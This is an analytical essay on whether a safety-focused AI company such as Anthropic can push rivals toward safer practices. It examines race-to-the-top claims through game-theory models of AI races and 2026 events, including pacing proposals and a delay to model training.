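# Race to the top or race to the bottom in AI: can one safety-focused company change what its rivals do?

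## The claim that one careful company can raise safety across the industry

AI companies are in a race to the top when one company's safety practices lead its rivals to match them, and in a race to the bottom when each company cuts safety because it expects the others to. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, has long given the race to the top as a reason for building a technology that its leaders regard as dangerous. They argue that a company that shows how to do the work responsibly can change how everyone else does it.

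A safety-focused company could change what its rivals do in two ways. Rivals may copy its safety practices, such as publishing the results of tests for dangerous capabilities, or they may develop new models more slowly because it has slowed down. They could copy all of its practices and still develop new models as quickly as before.

Bores, then a member of the New York State Assembly, gave the pessimistic account in *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry’s race to the bottom*: no company wants its models to cause harm, but once competitors skip safety steps and reach the market first, the rest face pressure to do the same. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) describe how this could happen in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, written when all three worked at OpenAI. One company moves money and time from safety to speed, which improves its expected place in the race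 and worsens everyone else's. The others then cut their own safety work to catch up. The companies end up in roughly the same positions as if nobody had cut safety, but each now has a riskier product. Askell and colleagues ask why this is not common among drug makers, who also gain from reaching the market early. The most likely explanation, they think, is that regulators, courts and customers penalize drug companies for their failures. In AI, those pressures looked weaker to them.

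### Amodei's case

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, does not dispute any of this. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) quotes him as writing in September 2026 that a race to the bottom, "spurred by commercial incentives", can make the risk of serious harm more acute. But he claims that an opposing force also exists and that one company can strengthen it. He made this argument most fully that November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026).

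The claim starts from the premise that the risk from AI depends on how developers train, test and release their models. A careful developer therefore lowers the risk from its own models, but Anthropic's theory also requires the total risk from every company's models to be lower than if Anthropic had never existed. That is a demanding standard, since anything Anthropic does to speed up the field counts against it.

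Amodei argues that one careful company can influence its rivals in several ways. Other companies can adopt the safety techniques Anthropic publishes, and detailed public analyses of risk help people outside the industry oversee it. Responsible practices also attract the best researchers, which gives competitors a reason to match those practices. Many of Anthropic's recruits, he writes, came because of a particular responsible practice, and when they accept, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this was the reason. After a few candidates have done so, those companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the media sometimes exert similar pressure. He compares these effects to Adam Smith's invisible hand. He considers them very strong, but he thinks people underestimate them because they come from many scattered private decisions.

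The hiring story is the most concrete evidence in the essay, since it involves a particular person whom a rival wanted and who now works elsewhere. But it comes from an interested party, who does not say how many such cases there were or identify X. A rival that is "much more interested" in a practice has also not necessarily adopted it. The case of Jacob Coxon, who joined Anthropic in 2026, offers a little outside support and a complication. The State of AI, citing an interview in the Wall Street Journal, reports that Anthropic's reputation for safety drew him there, and that he found the safety work sincere but hard to protect while competitors were moving.

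Amodei uses the phrase "race to the top" to mean showing that responsible practices are possible and using "market-like forces" to bring them about elsewhere. He writes that it does not mean hurrying to finish safe AI before somebody else finishes the unsafe kind. Any company that thought itself the safest could use that reading to justify any amount of speed.

Amodei grants that the strategy gives a company a reason to be in front. A leader does more to raise its rivals' standards, but being ahead also accelerates the field. He calls this a real tension and says Anthropic has navigated it imperfectly. It is less clear how much the strategy depends on being in front. In October 2026, Amodei answered criticism from Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI in a post that Mowshowitz (2026) reprints in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. He called the forces behind the race to the top "hugely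 more effective" when the company using them is at the frontier. Constantin (2026), in *I take responsibility*, reported this as a claim that the strategy works only at the frontier, but Amodei did not quite say that. According to a footnote in the November essay, the race to the top still works for a company that is not leading, only less powerfully. If so, Anthropic could give up its lead and keep some of its influence.

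Karpf points out that Amodei has a stake in the argument he is making. Anthropic is winning the commercial race that Amodei deplores, and in September it was preparing to sell shares to the public while talking about a $30 trillion market. A company in that position has a strong incentive to believe that the world is safer with it in the lead. That incentive is a good reason to check the argument, but it does not refute it.

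### Two companies and a reward for care

Game theory offers a way to check the claim. Suppose two companies each choose to be careful or fast without knowing the other's choice. The payoffs in the table are invented numbers, chosen to keep the arithmetic easy. Company A's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | B is careful | B is fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A is fast** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

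A best reply is the choice that serves a player best, given what the others do. If B is careful, A gets 3 by being careful and 4 by being fast. If B is fast, A gets 0 by being careful and 2 by being fast. Fast is A's best reply in both cases, and the same holds for B. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices in which every player's choice is a best reply to the others'. The only one here is for both companies to be fast, which earns them 2 each, although they would earn 3 each if both were careful.

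This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by cutting corners whatever the other does, even though both would do better if both were careful. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) defines the game only by the order of the payoffs. A player who cuts corners alone does best (4, for example), followed by two careful players (3 each), two corner-cutters (2 each), and a player who is careful alone (0).

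If A sets an example by promising to be careful, and B believes the promise completely, B's best reply is still to be fast. A's example only increases what B gains by racing, from 2 to 4.

If Amodei is right, the table omits an extra reward, b, that any careful company receives in recruits, customers and reputation. Adding it makes the payoff for being careful 3 + b against a careful rival and b against a fast one, while the payoffs for being fast remain 4 and 2. Being careful is then the best reply to a careful rival if b is more than 1, and to a fast rival if b is more than 2.

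When b is below 1, the game is still a prisoner's dilemma, and fast is always the best reply. When b is above 2, careful is always the best reply, and the dilemma is gone. Between 1 and 2, each company does best by matching its rival. At b = 1.5, for instance, a company facing a careful rival gets 4.5 by being careful and 4 by being fast, but against a fast rival it gets 1.5 by being careful and 2 by being fast. Game theorists call this an assurance game, or a stag hunt. It has two Nash equilibria, one with both companies careful and one with both fast. Both companies prefer the careful one, but they can get stuck in the fast one, because a company that switches to careful alone does worse.

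In an assurance game, a company's choice depends on how much it trusts its rival. According to Askell and colleagues, being careful is rational in general when it has a higher expected payoff than cutting corners, given the probability p that the rival is careful too. With the numbers above, being careful is worth 3p + b and cutting corners is worth 2 + 2p, so a company should be careful when p is greater than 2 − b. It must be more than 90 per cent sure that its rival will be careful if the reward b is 1.1, but only more than 10 per cent sure if b is 1.9.

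An example can matter here because care that rivals can see, and that a company could not easily reverse, raises p. Once p passes the threshold, the rival's best reply switches from fast to careful. When b is below 1, the threshold is above 1, so no example can raise p enough. When b is above 2, the rival would have been careful anyway. So with b fixed, one company's example can change its rival's best reply only in the assurance game. In the other cases, a leading company can change that reply only by changing b.

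Recruits fit this scheme a little awkwardly, since a researcher who joins one company is lost to another. Suppose that researchers worth x move from the fast company to the careful one, and that nobody moves when the two behave alike. A lone careful company then gets x, and its fast rival gets 4 − x. Matching a careful rival is better if 3 is more than 4 − x, and being careful against a fast rival is better if x is more than 2, so the thresholds for x are again 1 and 2. Amodei's story still holds, provided the careful company wins people whom the rival would otherwise have hired. If its extra recruits came from universities and the rival lost nothing, the rival would still compare 3 with 4 and stay fast.

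The tension that Amodei admits also appears in the table. Askell and colleagues expect close front-runners to have more trouble cooperating, because each gains more by getting ahead of a careful competitor. If that gain rises from 4 to 5, matching a careful rival requires a b above 2. Being careful against a fast rival already required a b above 2, so no value of b remains at which one company's example would change its rival's choice. A leader with rivals close behind may therefore raise b through its prominence while also raising the gain that b has to outweigh, and the table doesn't show which effect is larger.

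One objection to treating AI competition as a one-shot game is that companies choose how careful to be with every new model. A company that expects to face the same rival again can reward care and punish carelessness. In 1950, the mathematicians Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher had colleagues play a prisoner's dilemma a hundred times, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that the players sometimes cooperated. Askell and colleagues accept that a one-shot game probably makes the problem look harder than it is. They add that very rapid progress would make AI development more like a one-shot game, and Amodei writes that everything is now happening faster.

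A single value of b also obscures the difference between copying a practice and slowing down. Publishing a test report takes little effort, whereas a company that delays a model can lose its lead. The same reward may be enough to get rivals to publish reports but far too small to get them to delay models, in which case they will copy the practice and keep racing.

### What each mechanism changes

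The pressure from recruits, customers and the media works by raising b. Anthropic seems to think b is already high. The statement of values in its *Making AI systems you can rely on* describes a dynamic in which developers "must compete" to build the safest systems. It also calls safety a shared responsibility and adds that "the market agrees".

The evidence on customers is mixed. Steven Adler, in *Don't rely on a race to the top* (2025), points out that customers get upset when models prove unreliable or untrustworthy, and that companies then hurry to fix them. But Askell and colleagues argue that buyers can hardly judge how safe a complex model is, and that much of the harm would fall on people who never bought anything. Customers soon notice when a model misleads them, but they can't readily notice weak protection against a stranger's bioweapon, and may find strong protection a nuisance.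 Constantin reports that Amodei, in his October post, described Anthropic's biological safeguards as strict enough for biologists to joke about and said that rivals sometimes use this as a selling point against the company, which makes b negative for that safeguard with those customers.

Published techniques lower the cost of being careful. In the table, a saving for a careful company has the same effect as an equal increase in b, but a rival gets the saving even if no recruit or journalist notices its care. Showing that responsible practices are possible can also correct a rival's overestimate of their cost, because the rival sees another company adopt them and stay in business. Published methods spare other companies some research, but they don't remove the delay from holding a model for longer.

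Public analysis of risk affects companies' behaviour mainly through the law. Suppose a government imposes a penalty, f, on any company that cuts corners. A company then has reason to be careful if b + f is greater than 1 against a careful rival, or greater than 2 against a fast one. A legislature can set f as high as it needs to, which no company can do with b, and the penalty works even if rivals don't admire anyone's example. Amodei has never relied on example alone. Lawfare quotes an earlier essay in which he called for voluntary steps by companies together with government actions "that bind everyone". His November essay proposes legislation that would require risk assessment, audits and embedded evaluators (outside assessors with access close to an employee's), and would limit the speed of development. According to *Dario Amodei renews call for AI guardrails with second public essay*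 (Parks, 2026), the question could reach a decisive point in the next Congress. Adler, who starts from a more sceptical position, similarly argues that a race to the top must go together with "lifting up the floor", and says that to his knowledge Anthropic has never claimed the race would be enough by itself.

A leading company's influence on the law can raise or lower f. In his reply to Calvin, Amodei counted Anthropic's "key role" in SB 53, California's AI safety law, among the company's costly choices, and said it had argued for a stronger version than the one that passed. One of Calvin's complaints was about a draft bill Anthropic had shared with Congress that would have overridden significant parts of state law. Mowshowitz judged the draft stronger than a competing federal bill in some ways and weaker in others. Because it would have displaced so much state law, he did not think it was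 clearly better than passing nothing. Amodei agreed that Anthropic could have handled the matter better.

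## "Racing to the Precipice" and what one careful team changes in it

In the two-company game, each company is either careful or fast, and the payoffs don't include the probability of disaster. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) lets teams choose any level of care and calculates the probability of disaster. It appeared as a technical report of the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford University, and later models of AI races build on it.

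In the model, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ with every value equally likely, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Every team gets 0 in a disaster. If the AI works, the winner gets 1 and each loser gets 1 − e, where e is enmity, or how much a team loses when another team succeeds first. Enmity ranges from 0, where the team loses nothing, to 1, where it loses as much as in a disaster.

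Dropping every precaution adds one point to a team's score, so µ measures how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. When µ is 10, recklessness rarely makes up for a lack of skill, but when µ is 0.5, a reckless team can overtake any fully careful one.

### How much safety the teams choose

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought AI research in 2013 was close to this, because organisations knew their resources but not how hard AI would be to build. In this case, all n teams face the same choice, so they pick the same safety level s and each wins with probability 1/n.

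If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth s to the team and losing to an equally careful rival is worth (1 − e)s, so winning is worth es more than losing and the expected gain is ε × es/µ. But the team's AI is also slightly riskier in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway, an expected loss of ε/n. The team has no reason to change its safety when es/µ = 1/n, so the equilibrium is s = µ/(en), or full safety if that number is above 1.

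When everyone knows everyone's capability, only the leader's gap over the second team, Δ, matters. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can accept defeat and get (1 − e)s, or cut its own safety to just below s − Δ, win, and get about s − Δ. The second team does better by overtaking if s is greater than Δ/e, so Δ/e (again capped at 1) is the highest safety the leader can choose without being overtaken. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) generalises the model and gives the second team's safety as 1 − e times the leader's. At e = 1, the second team takes no precautions and still loses, but the leader can't be more careful without letting it win.

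In the remaining case, each team knows only its own capability, x. Its equilibrium safety level is x/(en − e + 1), capped at 1, so stronger teams are more careful.

With three teams, µ = 1.5 and enmity e = 1, the winner's average safety is 0.5 when no team knows any team's capabilities, 0.375 when each team knows only its own, and slightly less than 0.375 when each knows everyone's. The table gives the probability of disaster in each case, and what happens if a fourth team joins or enmity halves.

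| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three teams, e = 1 | 50% | 62.5% | 63% |
| Four teams, e = 1 | 62.5% | 70% | 70% |
| Three teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 44% | 40% |

Information increases the danger because a team without it can't tell whether cutting corners would win it the race or only spoil a race it was about to win. A team that knows it is weak rarely expects to win, so it has little to lose by being reckless. Private knowledge is therefore most dangerous when every team is weak. If everyone knows all the capabilities, the danger comes from a second team close behind the leader. As µ grows, the chance of such a close race shrinks in proportion to 1/µ, while the chance that all n teams are weak shrinks much faster, in proportion to 1/µⁿ.

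This result is not a reason for AI companies to hide their safety reports, because the information in the model is about who is ahead, and an analysis of a system's dangers may reveal little about that. The result also depends on the team with the better score always winning. Emery-Xu and colleagues add luck, so that a team with a lower score sometimes wins, and find that public knowledge is riskier than private knowledge only when a small lead almost guarantees a win. Otherwise public knowledge is safer, because teams that discover they are far apart compete less.

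Enmity has the largest effect in the table. Armstrong and colleagues suggest lowering it by building trust, sharing technology or merging projects. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) study a pledge by every company to give away part of the prize if it wins. By the paper's formula, enmity falls by a third if each company pledges half the prize to causes that all of them rank halfway between their own success and a disaster. That would cut the 50 per cent risk in the table to 25 per cent. But the pledge takes effect only once all the competitors have signed.

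### One team that is always careful

Armstrong and colleagues do not consider a team that commits to full safety whatever its rivals do. The calculations below extend their model to that case and do not come from their paper. They assume that all capabilities are known, that e = 1, and that the rivals believe the commitment.

Suppose two teams have capabilities of 1.0 and 0.9. Without a commitment, the leader chooses a safety level of s = 0.1, equal to the gap between them, and the risk of disaster is 90 per cent. If the leader commits to s = 1, its score falls to 0. The follower can then win with any safety level below 0.9 and has no reason to go much lower. The careful team loses the race, but the risk drops to about 10 per cent.

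If the follower commits instead, its score is −0.1, and the leader can take every precaution and still win, so the risk falls to zero. The follower is no worse off, because it was going to lose anyway.

The leader's commitment helps only in a close race. For any gap Δ below 1, the risk is about Δ if the leader commits and 1 − Δ if it races. With a gap of 0.8, the commitment would raise the risk from 20 to 80 per cent, because a follower that far behind has to give up most of its safety to win.

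At an enmity of e = 1, a leader has no selfish reason to commit, since it gives up its one-in-ten chance of success and gets nothing in return. Lower enmity can change that. At e = 0.5 and a gap of 0.1, the leader would do better to commit and lose, because racing is worth 0.2 to it and losing to a rival with a safety level of 0.9 is worth 0.45.

Adding a third team at 0.8 to the teams at 1.0 and 0.9 leaves the starting risk at 90 per cent. The leader's commitment no longer lowers that risk, because the other two teams still race each other across a gap of 0.1. If the second team commits, the leader still races the third team, which is 0.2 behind, so the risk falls only to 80 per cent. A commitment by the third team does not change the risk. Amodei writes of a "sizable number" of actors that can build powerful AI, which makes the three-team case more realistic.

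If all three teams had to choose s = 1, the risk would be zero and the leader would still win. Its expected payoff would rise from 0.1 to 1, and the other two would be no worse off. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models development speed and similarly finds that one lab's restraint achieves much less than a common rule.

### Where the race to the top departs from the model

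When *Racing to the Precipice* appeared in a journal in 2016, Armstrong and colleagues added to the abstract that the results suggest how to make development safer if they also hold in more realistic models. Amodei's argument conflicts with some of the model's assumptions but is compatible with others.

*Racing to the Precipice* assumes that nobody rewards a team for being careful, and this is the assumption Amodei most clearly rejects. In the model, teams compete only on a score that safety lowers, and a team gains nothing from its precautions except a better chance that its own AI works. The model therefore leaves out b, the reward from recruits, customers and reputation. Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that Anthropic aims "to make safety something on which AI companies compete".

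The model also has no safety techniques to share, but they are easy to add. Suppose one team publishes a method that halves how much a given level of safety slows everyone down. Skill then matters twice as much relative to precautions, which has the same effect as doubling µ from 1.5 to 3. In the three-team example with e = 1, the risk falls from 50 per cent to zero if nobody knows any capabilities, from 62.5 to 25 per cent if teams know their own, and from 63 to 40 per cent if they know everyone's. Rivals adopt the method because it lets them take the same precautions with less delay, even if they don't admire the team that published it or fear losing staff to it. This is the best support the model offers for Amodei's case, though halving the slowdown would be a large achievement for one company's research. The method also reduces the risk less when teams know they are nearly tied. With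 a gap of 0.1, the risk falls only from 90 to 80 per cent.

Capabilities in the model are fixed, whereas in Amodei's account of hiring, researchers move to the more responsible company. That movement could increase the risk. In the two-team example with a committed leader, the risk equals the gap in capability. Recruits who widen the gap from 0.1 to 0.5 raise the risk from 10 to 50 per cent, because the follower has to cut more corners to beat a stronger careful rival. The careful leader wins only when the gap reaches 1, and then the risk disappears. This is a harsher version of the tension Amodei admits between raising rivals' standards and speeding up their work, and it applies only if the rivals would rather cut corners than copy the practice that attracted the recruits.

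He also needs more than one round, because rivals have to see a practice, lose some candidates over it and then respond. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) classify Armstrong and colleagues' model as a static game, in which firms decide once and for all, while their own model lets firms respond to each other over time. Armstrong and colleagues do, however, imagine teams reaching the equilibrium through a series of small cuts in safety, each a response to the last. They call this a ratchet and describe only downward steps, although a leader in their model can also gain by raising its safety, as in the two-team example when the follower commits.

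Amodei can accept the assumption that the winner takes everything, since he agrees that commercial competition drives a race to the bottom. But the assumption describes AI companies poorly, because they sell competing models at the same time and each can cause harm. Without it, a careful company would do some direct good even if it didn't win, because its own models would be less dangerous. But Emery-Xu and colleagues find that teams take fewer precautions when the loser's safety also counts, because each team gets only part of the benefit of its own care. When luck matters more, a small lead is less likely to decide the race, so teams gain less by cutting corners and the race is usually safer.

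### Adding one more company

Anthropic's theory compares the world with Anthropic to a world without it, so the effect of an extra team matters as much as the effect of a careful team. In the table, at e = 1, a fourth team raises the risk from 50 to 62.5 per cent when nobody knows any capabilities, and from about 63 to 70 per cent when teams know their own or everyone's.

Armstrong and colleagues therefore favour encouraging teams to merge. They found one exception, which occurs when teams know only their own capabilities and skill matters a great deal, because having more teams then makes a weak and reckless winner less likely. By their formula, at e = 1 a fourth team lowers the risk only if µ is above about 7.6, where the risk is already below 2 per cent.

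Those figures describe a newcomer that races like everyone else. A newcomer that commits to full safety does better, but it can still leave the world worse off than if it had stayed out. The following example again extends the model. Suppose two teams race with µ = 1.5 and e = 1, and neither knows any capabilities. Each chooses s = 0.75, and the risk is 25 per cent. A third team then enters and commits to s = 1. Despite its precautions, it wins about 15 per cent of the time, and its AI never causes a disaster. The other two now win about 43 per cent of the time each, instead of 50, so they have less to lose by cutting corners and lower their safety to 0.64. One of them wins 85 per cent of the time, with a 36 per cent chance of disaster, so the total risk rises to 31 per cent.

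An ordinary third team would have raised the risk to 50 per cent, while the careful one raises it by only six points. To meet Amodei's standard, though, the careful team has to lower the risk, which it could do by publishing its methods. If safety then slowed every team down by about 12 per cent less, the risk would return to 25 per cent, and any larger improvement would bring it below its level before the newcomer arrived. When µ is below about 1, however, the careful newcomer makes almost no difference.

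In the version of the model where teams know each other's capabilities, a newcomer can also lower the risk by being far ahead and using its lead to take precautions. Suppose the existing teams are at 1.0 and 0.9 with e = 1, which puts the risk at 90 per cent. A newcomer at 1.5 has enough of a lead to choose a safety level of 0.5, which lowers the risk to 50 per cent. If it insisted on full safety, its score would drop to 0.5, the other two would race past it, and the risk would stay at 90 per cent. A newcomer that only joins the close group at the front and races like the others makes things worse. At 0.95, it would halve the leader's gap and raise the risk to 95 per cent.

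More recent work also finds that extra competitors add danger, with some exceptions. In Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn's *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026), companies divide limited resources between speed and safety, and when the same total is split among more companies, they put a larger share into speed. Above a critical number of companies, they race even though they expect reaching the goal to leave them worse off. But "cautious public entry" by an additional developer can improve welfare in some environments.

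All these comparisons assume that the other teams would have been the same without the newcomer. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that their model also takes entry into the race as given. If the new company's researchers would otherwise have strengthened an existing one, or if another company would have taken its place, the number of teams is a poor guide to what founding the new company changed.

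## Whether rivals slow down when one company does

In September 2026, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* called for pacing, which means holding the growth of AI capabilities to a speed that safety work can match. This would require a bigger sacrifice from companies than adopting a new safety practice. One reason he gave was that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer. His plan had three steps. First, companies would admit embedded evaluators. Second, democratic governments and industry would govern the pace together. Third, the United States would seek coordination with China while keeping its export controls. Anthropic committed to the first step on its own.

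Fudenberg and Koh note that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon voiced support. But a company can support slowing down together and still keep racing when only one rival slows. Their model, published the same month, shows when two profit-seeking firms would hold back without a government forcing them to.

### Two firms and a rising safety threshold

Each firm chooses a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing) and can change it at any time. Its capability is the sum of its past speed. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and institutional preparedness, rises at a steady speed g between 0 and 1. Neither firm creates any risk while both are at or below the threshold. Once the leader passes it, a disaster can happen at any moment, and the risk grows as the leader moves further above it. A disaster permanently ends both firms'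 profits.

Until then, a firm's profits grow at rate α as its own capability rises and shrink at rate β as its rival's capability rises. If α = 2 and β = 1, one more unit of capability multiplies a firm's own profits by about 7.4 and divides its rival's by about 2.7. Because α is larger than β, two firms that advance at the same pace both earn more.

Firms that pace along the threshold run no risk, but if g = 1/2, their profits grow half as fast as in a race. The growth they give up is (1 − g)(α − β) = 0.5. Fudenberg and Koh compare this with the effective hazard, the constant rate of disaster that would make an endless race as unattractive as the actual, changing risk does. An effective hazard of 0.5 means a 39 per cent chance of disaster in the time a racing firm takes to gain one unit of capability. If the effective hazard is below 0.5, racing is worth more to both firms than pacing. Either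 firm can secure at least the racing payoff by racing, whatever the other does, so joint pacing cannot last.

A firm whose rival will race regardless needs a greater hazard to justify slowing down. By slowing from 1 to g, it gives up growth of (1 − g)α = 1, and its rival's progress hurts it as much as before, so slowing alone benefits it only if the effective hazard is above 1. When the hazard is that high, pacing is an equilibrium and all-out racing is not, because a leader gains by slowing for a while even if its rival never does.

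Between 0.5 and 1, both racing and pacing are equilibria, as in the assurance game. The width of this range, (1 − g)β, is what a firm gains when its rival slows too.

Fudenberg and Koh work through a case with an effective hazard of 0.9, in which the leader starts at 0.2, on the safety threshold, and the follower at 0.1. The leader slows to the threshold's speed while the follower races until it draws level. If the follower then keeps racing, the leader has to race again without its lead, and its payoff is 0.340, compared with 0.345 if it had raced from the start. If the follower slows down instead, both firms stay safe from then on, and the leader's payoff is 0.370 by the paper's formulas.

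If the leader slows first, it therefore loses about 1.5 per cent if the follower doesn't slow too, and gains about 7 per cent if the follower does. On these numbers, which extend the paper's example, the leader should slow first whenever it sees more than a 17 per cent chance that the follower will do the same. A long lead makes waiting less worthwhile, because the follower takes longer to catch up. With a lead of more than about 0.3, the leader does better to race permanently than to wait, even if it is certain that the follower would slow once it caught up.

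Published safety research could help by raising g. Suppose the hazard is 0.4 at any distance above the threshold. When g = 1/2, racing is the only equilibrium. At g = 3/4, the cutoffs fall to 0.25 and 0.5, and pacing becomes possible, though racing is still an equilibrium. Fudenberg and Koh find that when risk rises in proportion to the distance, racing remains possible even if safety progresses almost as fast as the maximum speed of development.

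The analysis so far assumes that each firm sees its rival's capability immediately. Real companies work on models for months before releasing them, so Fudenberg and Koh add a lag, L, before anyone else can observe a model and before it earns money or creates risk. A firm that secretly races during the lag builds a lead of (1 − g)L. Its rival starts racing when it finds out, but the first firm keeps its lead. The formulas imply that with a constant hazard of 0.9, pacing can survive a lag of up to about 0.61 of the time a racing firm needs to gain one unit of capability. With a hazard of 0.6, the limit drops to about 0.09. If the hazard is above the upper cutoff, pacing can survive any lag. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators could shorten the lag by reporting on models before release.

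### Three labs and one that slows

Gan asks how much risk remains if only one of three labs slows down. In Gan's model, each lab chooses what share of its computing power to spend on making models more capable. A catastrophe at any lab wipes out the potential gains for all three. If none occurs, the labs compete for a commercial prize, which a lab is more likely to win if it arrives earlier. A one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5.

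The race runs from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every domain. When all three labs use half their computing power for capability research, the race takes 18 months and carries a 75 per cent risk of catastrophe. The best share for the three labs jointly would be 0.06 per cent, which would lengthen the race to 69 months. The table gives Gan's results when one lab cuts its capability research alone and when a common rule imposes the same cut on every lab.

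| Restrained lab's research share | Rivals' research share | Risk if one lab slows | Risk under a common rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no restraint) | 50% | 75% | 75% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |

Most of the drop in risk from 75 to 57 per cent comes from the restrained lab itself. By Gan's formula, risk would fall to about 61 per cent even if the rivals did not react, because one of three sources of danger would almost disappear. The rivals' slowdown accounts for only the remaining four points.

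When one lab slows down, its rivals may slow down or speed up. Let Π be the value of the prize and B what each lab keeps if there is no catastrophe, whether or not it wins. If one of N equal labs slows slightly, the others slow too when Π/B is greater than N(N − 2) and speed up when it is smaller. The slowdown raises the rivals' chances of winning, which gives them more to lose in a catastrophe and so a reason to slow down. But it can also make a head start more useful to them, and so give them a reason to speed up, because a head start shifts the odds most when they are near even. The threshold is 0 for two labs, 3 for three and 8 for four, so when there are many labs, the others slow down only if the prize is large relative to B. Gan's main case has three labs and Π/B = 3, which is at the threshold, so a very small slowdown has no effect on rivals.

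A common rule does much better because a lab acting alone ignores most of the benefit of delay. A racing lab accepts another month of delay only if that month removes 33 times as much hazard as the labs would require if they decided together, because it bears only a third of the danger its speed adds and fears losing the prize. For the same reasons, the three labs would not keep a voluntary pledge to stay at the 0.06 per cent share.

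Gan's inputs are illustrative. The 75 per cent figure comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan assumed the 50 per cent share and then set the strength of the contest to match it. If the starting risk is 25 per cent, a common rule at the jointly best share lowers it to about 4 per cent. Each lab also chooses one research share for the whole period, so no lab can reward another's restraint later. Such rewards sustain pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's middle range, so the 57 per cent may understate what a credible offer to slow together could achieve.

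In Gan's model, racing labs race faster when every lab adopts a higher standard of safety work. The model fixes safety effort at 5 per cent of computing power. When Gan raises it to 25 per cent at every lab, the racing labs also raise their capability research from 50 to 75 per cent, and the risk falls only to 54 per cent.

### What companies did when slowing had a price

In 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause even if its rivals did not. The promise had been part of its safety framework, a published policy on which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it will do if it finds them, until version 3.0. Anthropic's reason was that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the world could end up less safe.

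The models give this argument mixed support. In Gan's model, one lab's restraint lowers the risk even though its rivals keep going. But that result assumes three labs that are equally dangerous at the same speed, and Anthropic's argument is about rivals that are more dangerous. In the extension of Armstrong and colleagues' model to three closely matched teams, a leader that insists on full safety loses the race and leaves the risk unchanged. In the middle range of Fudenberg and Koh's model, a company gives its rivals a reason to slow down by offering to keep pacing only if they join in, but not by promising to pause regardless of what they do.

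In his October reply to Calvin, Amodei defended Anthropic's willingness to make sacrifices, but neither the work on SB 53 nor the strict biological safeguards he mentioned involved developing models more slowly. He went further in his November essay, writing that Anthropic had many times given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead". Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when it loses out in the near term, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes is left no choice by events. Past sacrifices could still matter to rivals because they make it more believable that Anthropic would keep to a joint slowdown.

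The clearest sacrifice of speed came on 30 November 2026, when Anthropic postponed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. According to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), Amodei said no particular incident had prompted the decision and that the company would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with safety progress by January. He called six weeks substantial because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

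The delay is small by another measure. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had estimated a few weeks earlier that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before. At that rate, a company that stopped completely for six weeks would still make about as much progress in the other 46 weeks of the year as it used to make in 92 weeks.

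Anthropic also adopted a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model in research to improve later ones (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, according to Reuters (cited in Parekh, 2026, *AI*). The wait Anthropic adopted alone is thus less than a quarter as long as the one he wants for every company.

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement. This is weak evidence that investors will keep rewarding a company for slowing down, because it covers one day's trading and Anthropic had listed only on 19 November.

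### OpenAI's response

On the same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published an OpenAI essay, *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed limits, to be revised over time, on how much smarter than people AI may become, and they wanted developers to show sufficient safeguards before passing each new capability threshold. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, describes the aim as getting AI companies to agree on the limits. Downes (2026), in a commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, dismissed the proposal as a fancy way of saying there are no limits.

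OpenAI was offering to support a common rule, which requires little of it until the rule exists. Neither ABC News nor Lotz reported that any rival had delayed training in response to Anthropic, but both were writing on the day of the announcement. By 5 December rivals had had less than a week to respond, which is too short to judge whether the delay would change their plans.

OpenAI had made a greater competitive sacrifice eight days earlier, when Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published its pretraining losses, which measure how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, acknowledged that the figures give competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands. He thought the urgency of shared safety measures outweighed this, and linked to Amodei's September essay when he said so. Amodei's call may therefore have contributed to the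 disclosure, but the training delay cannot have.

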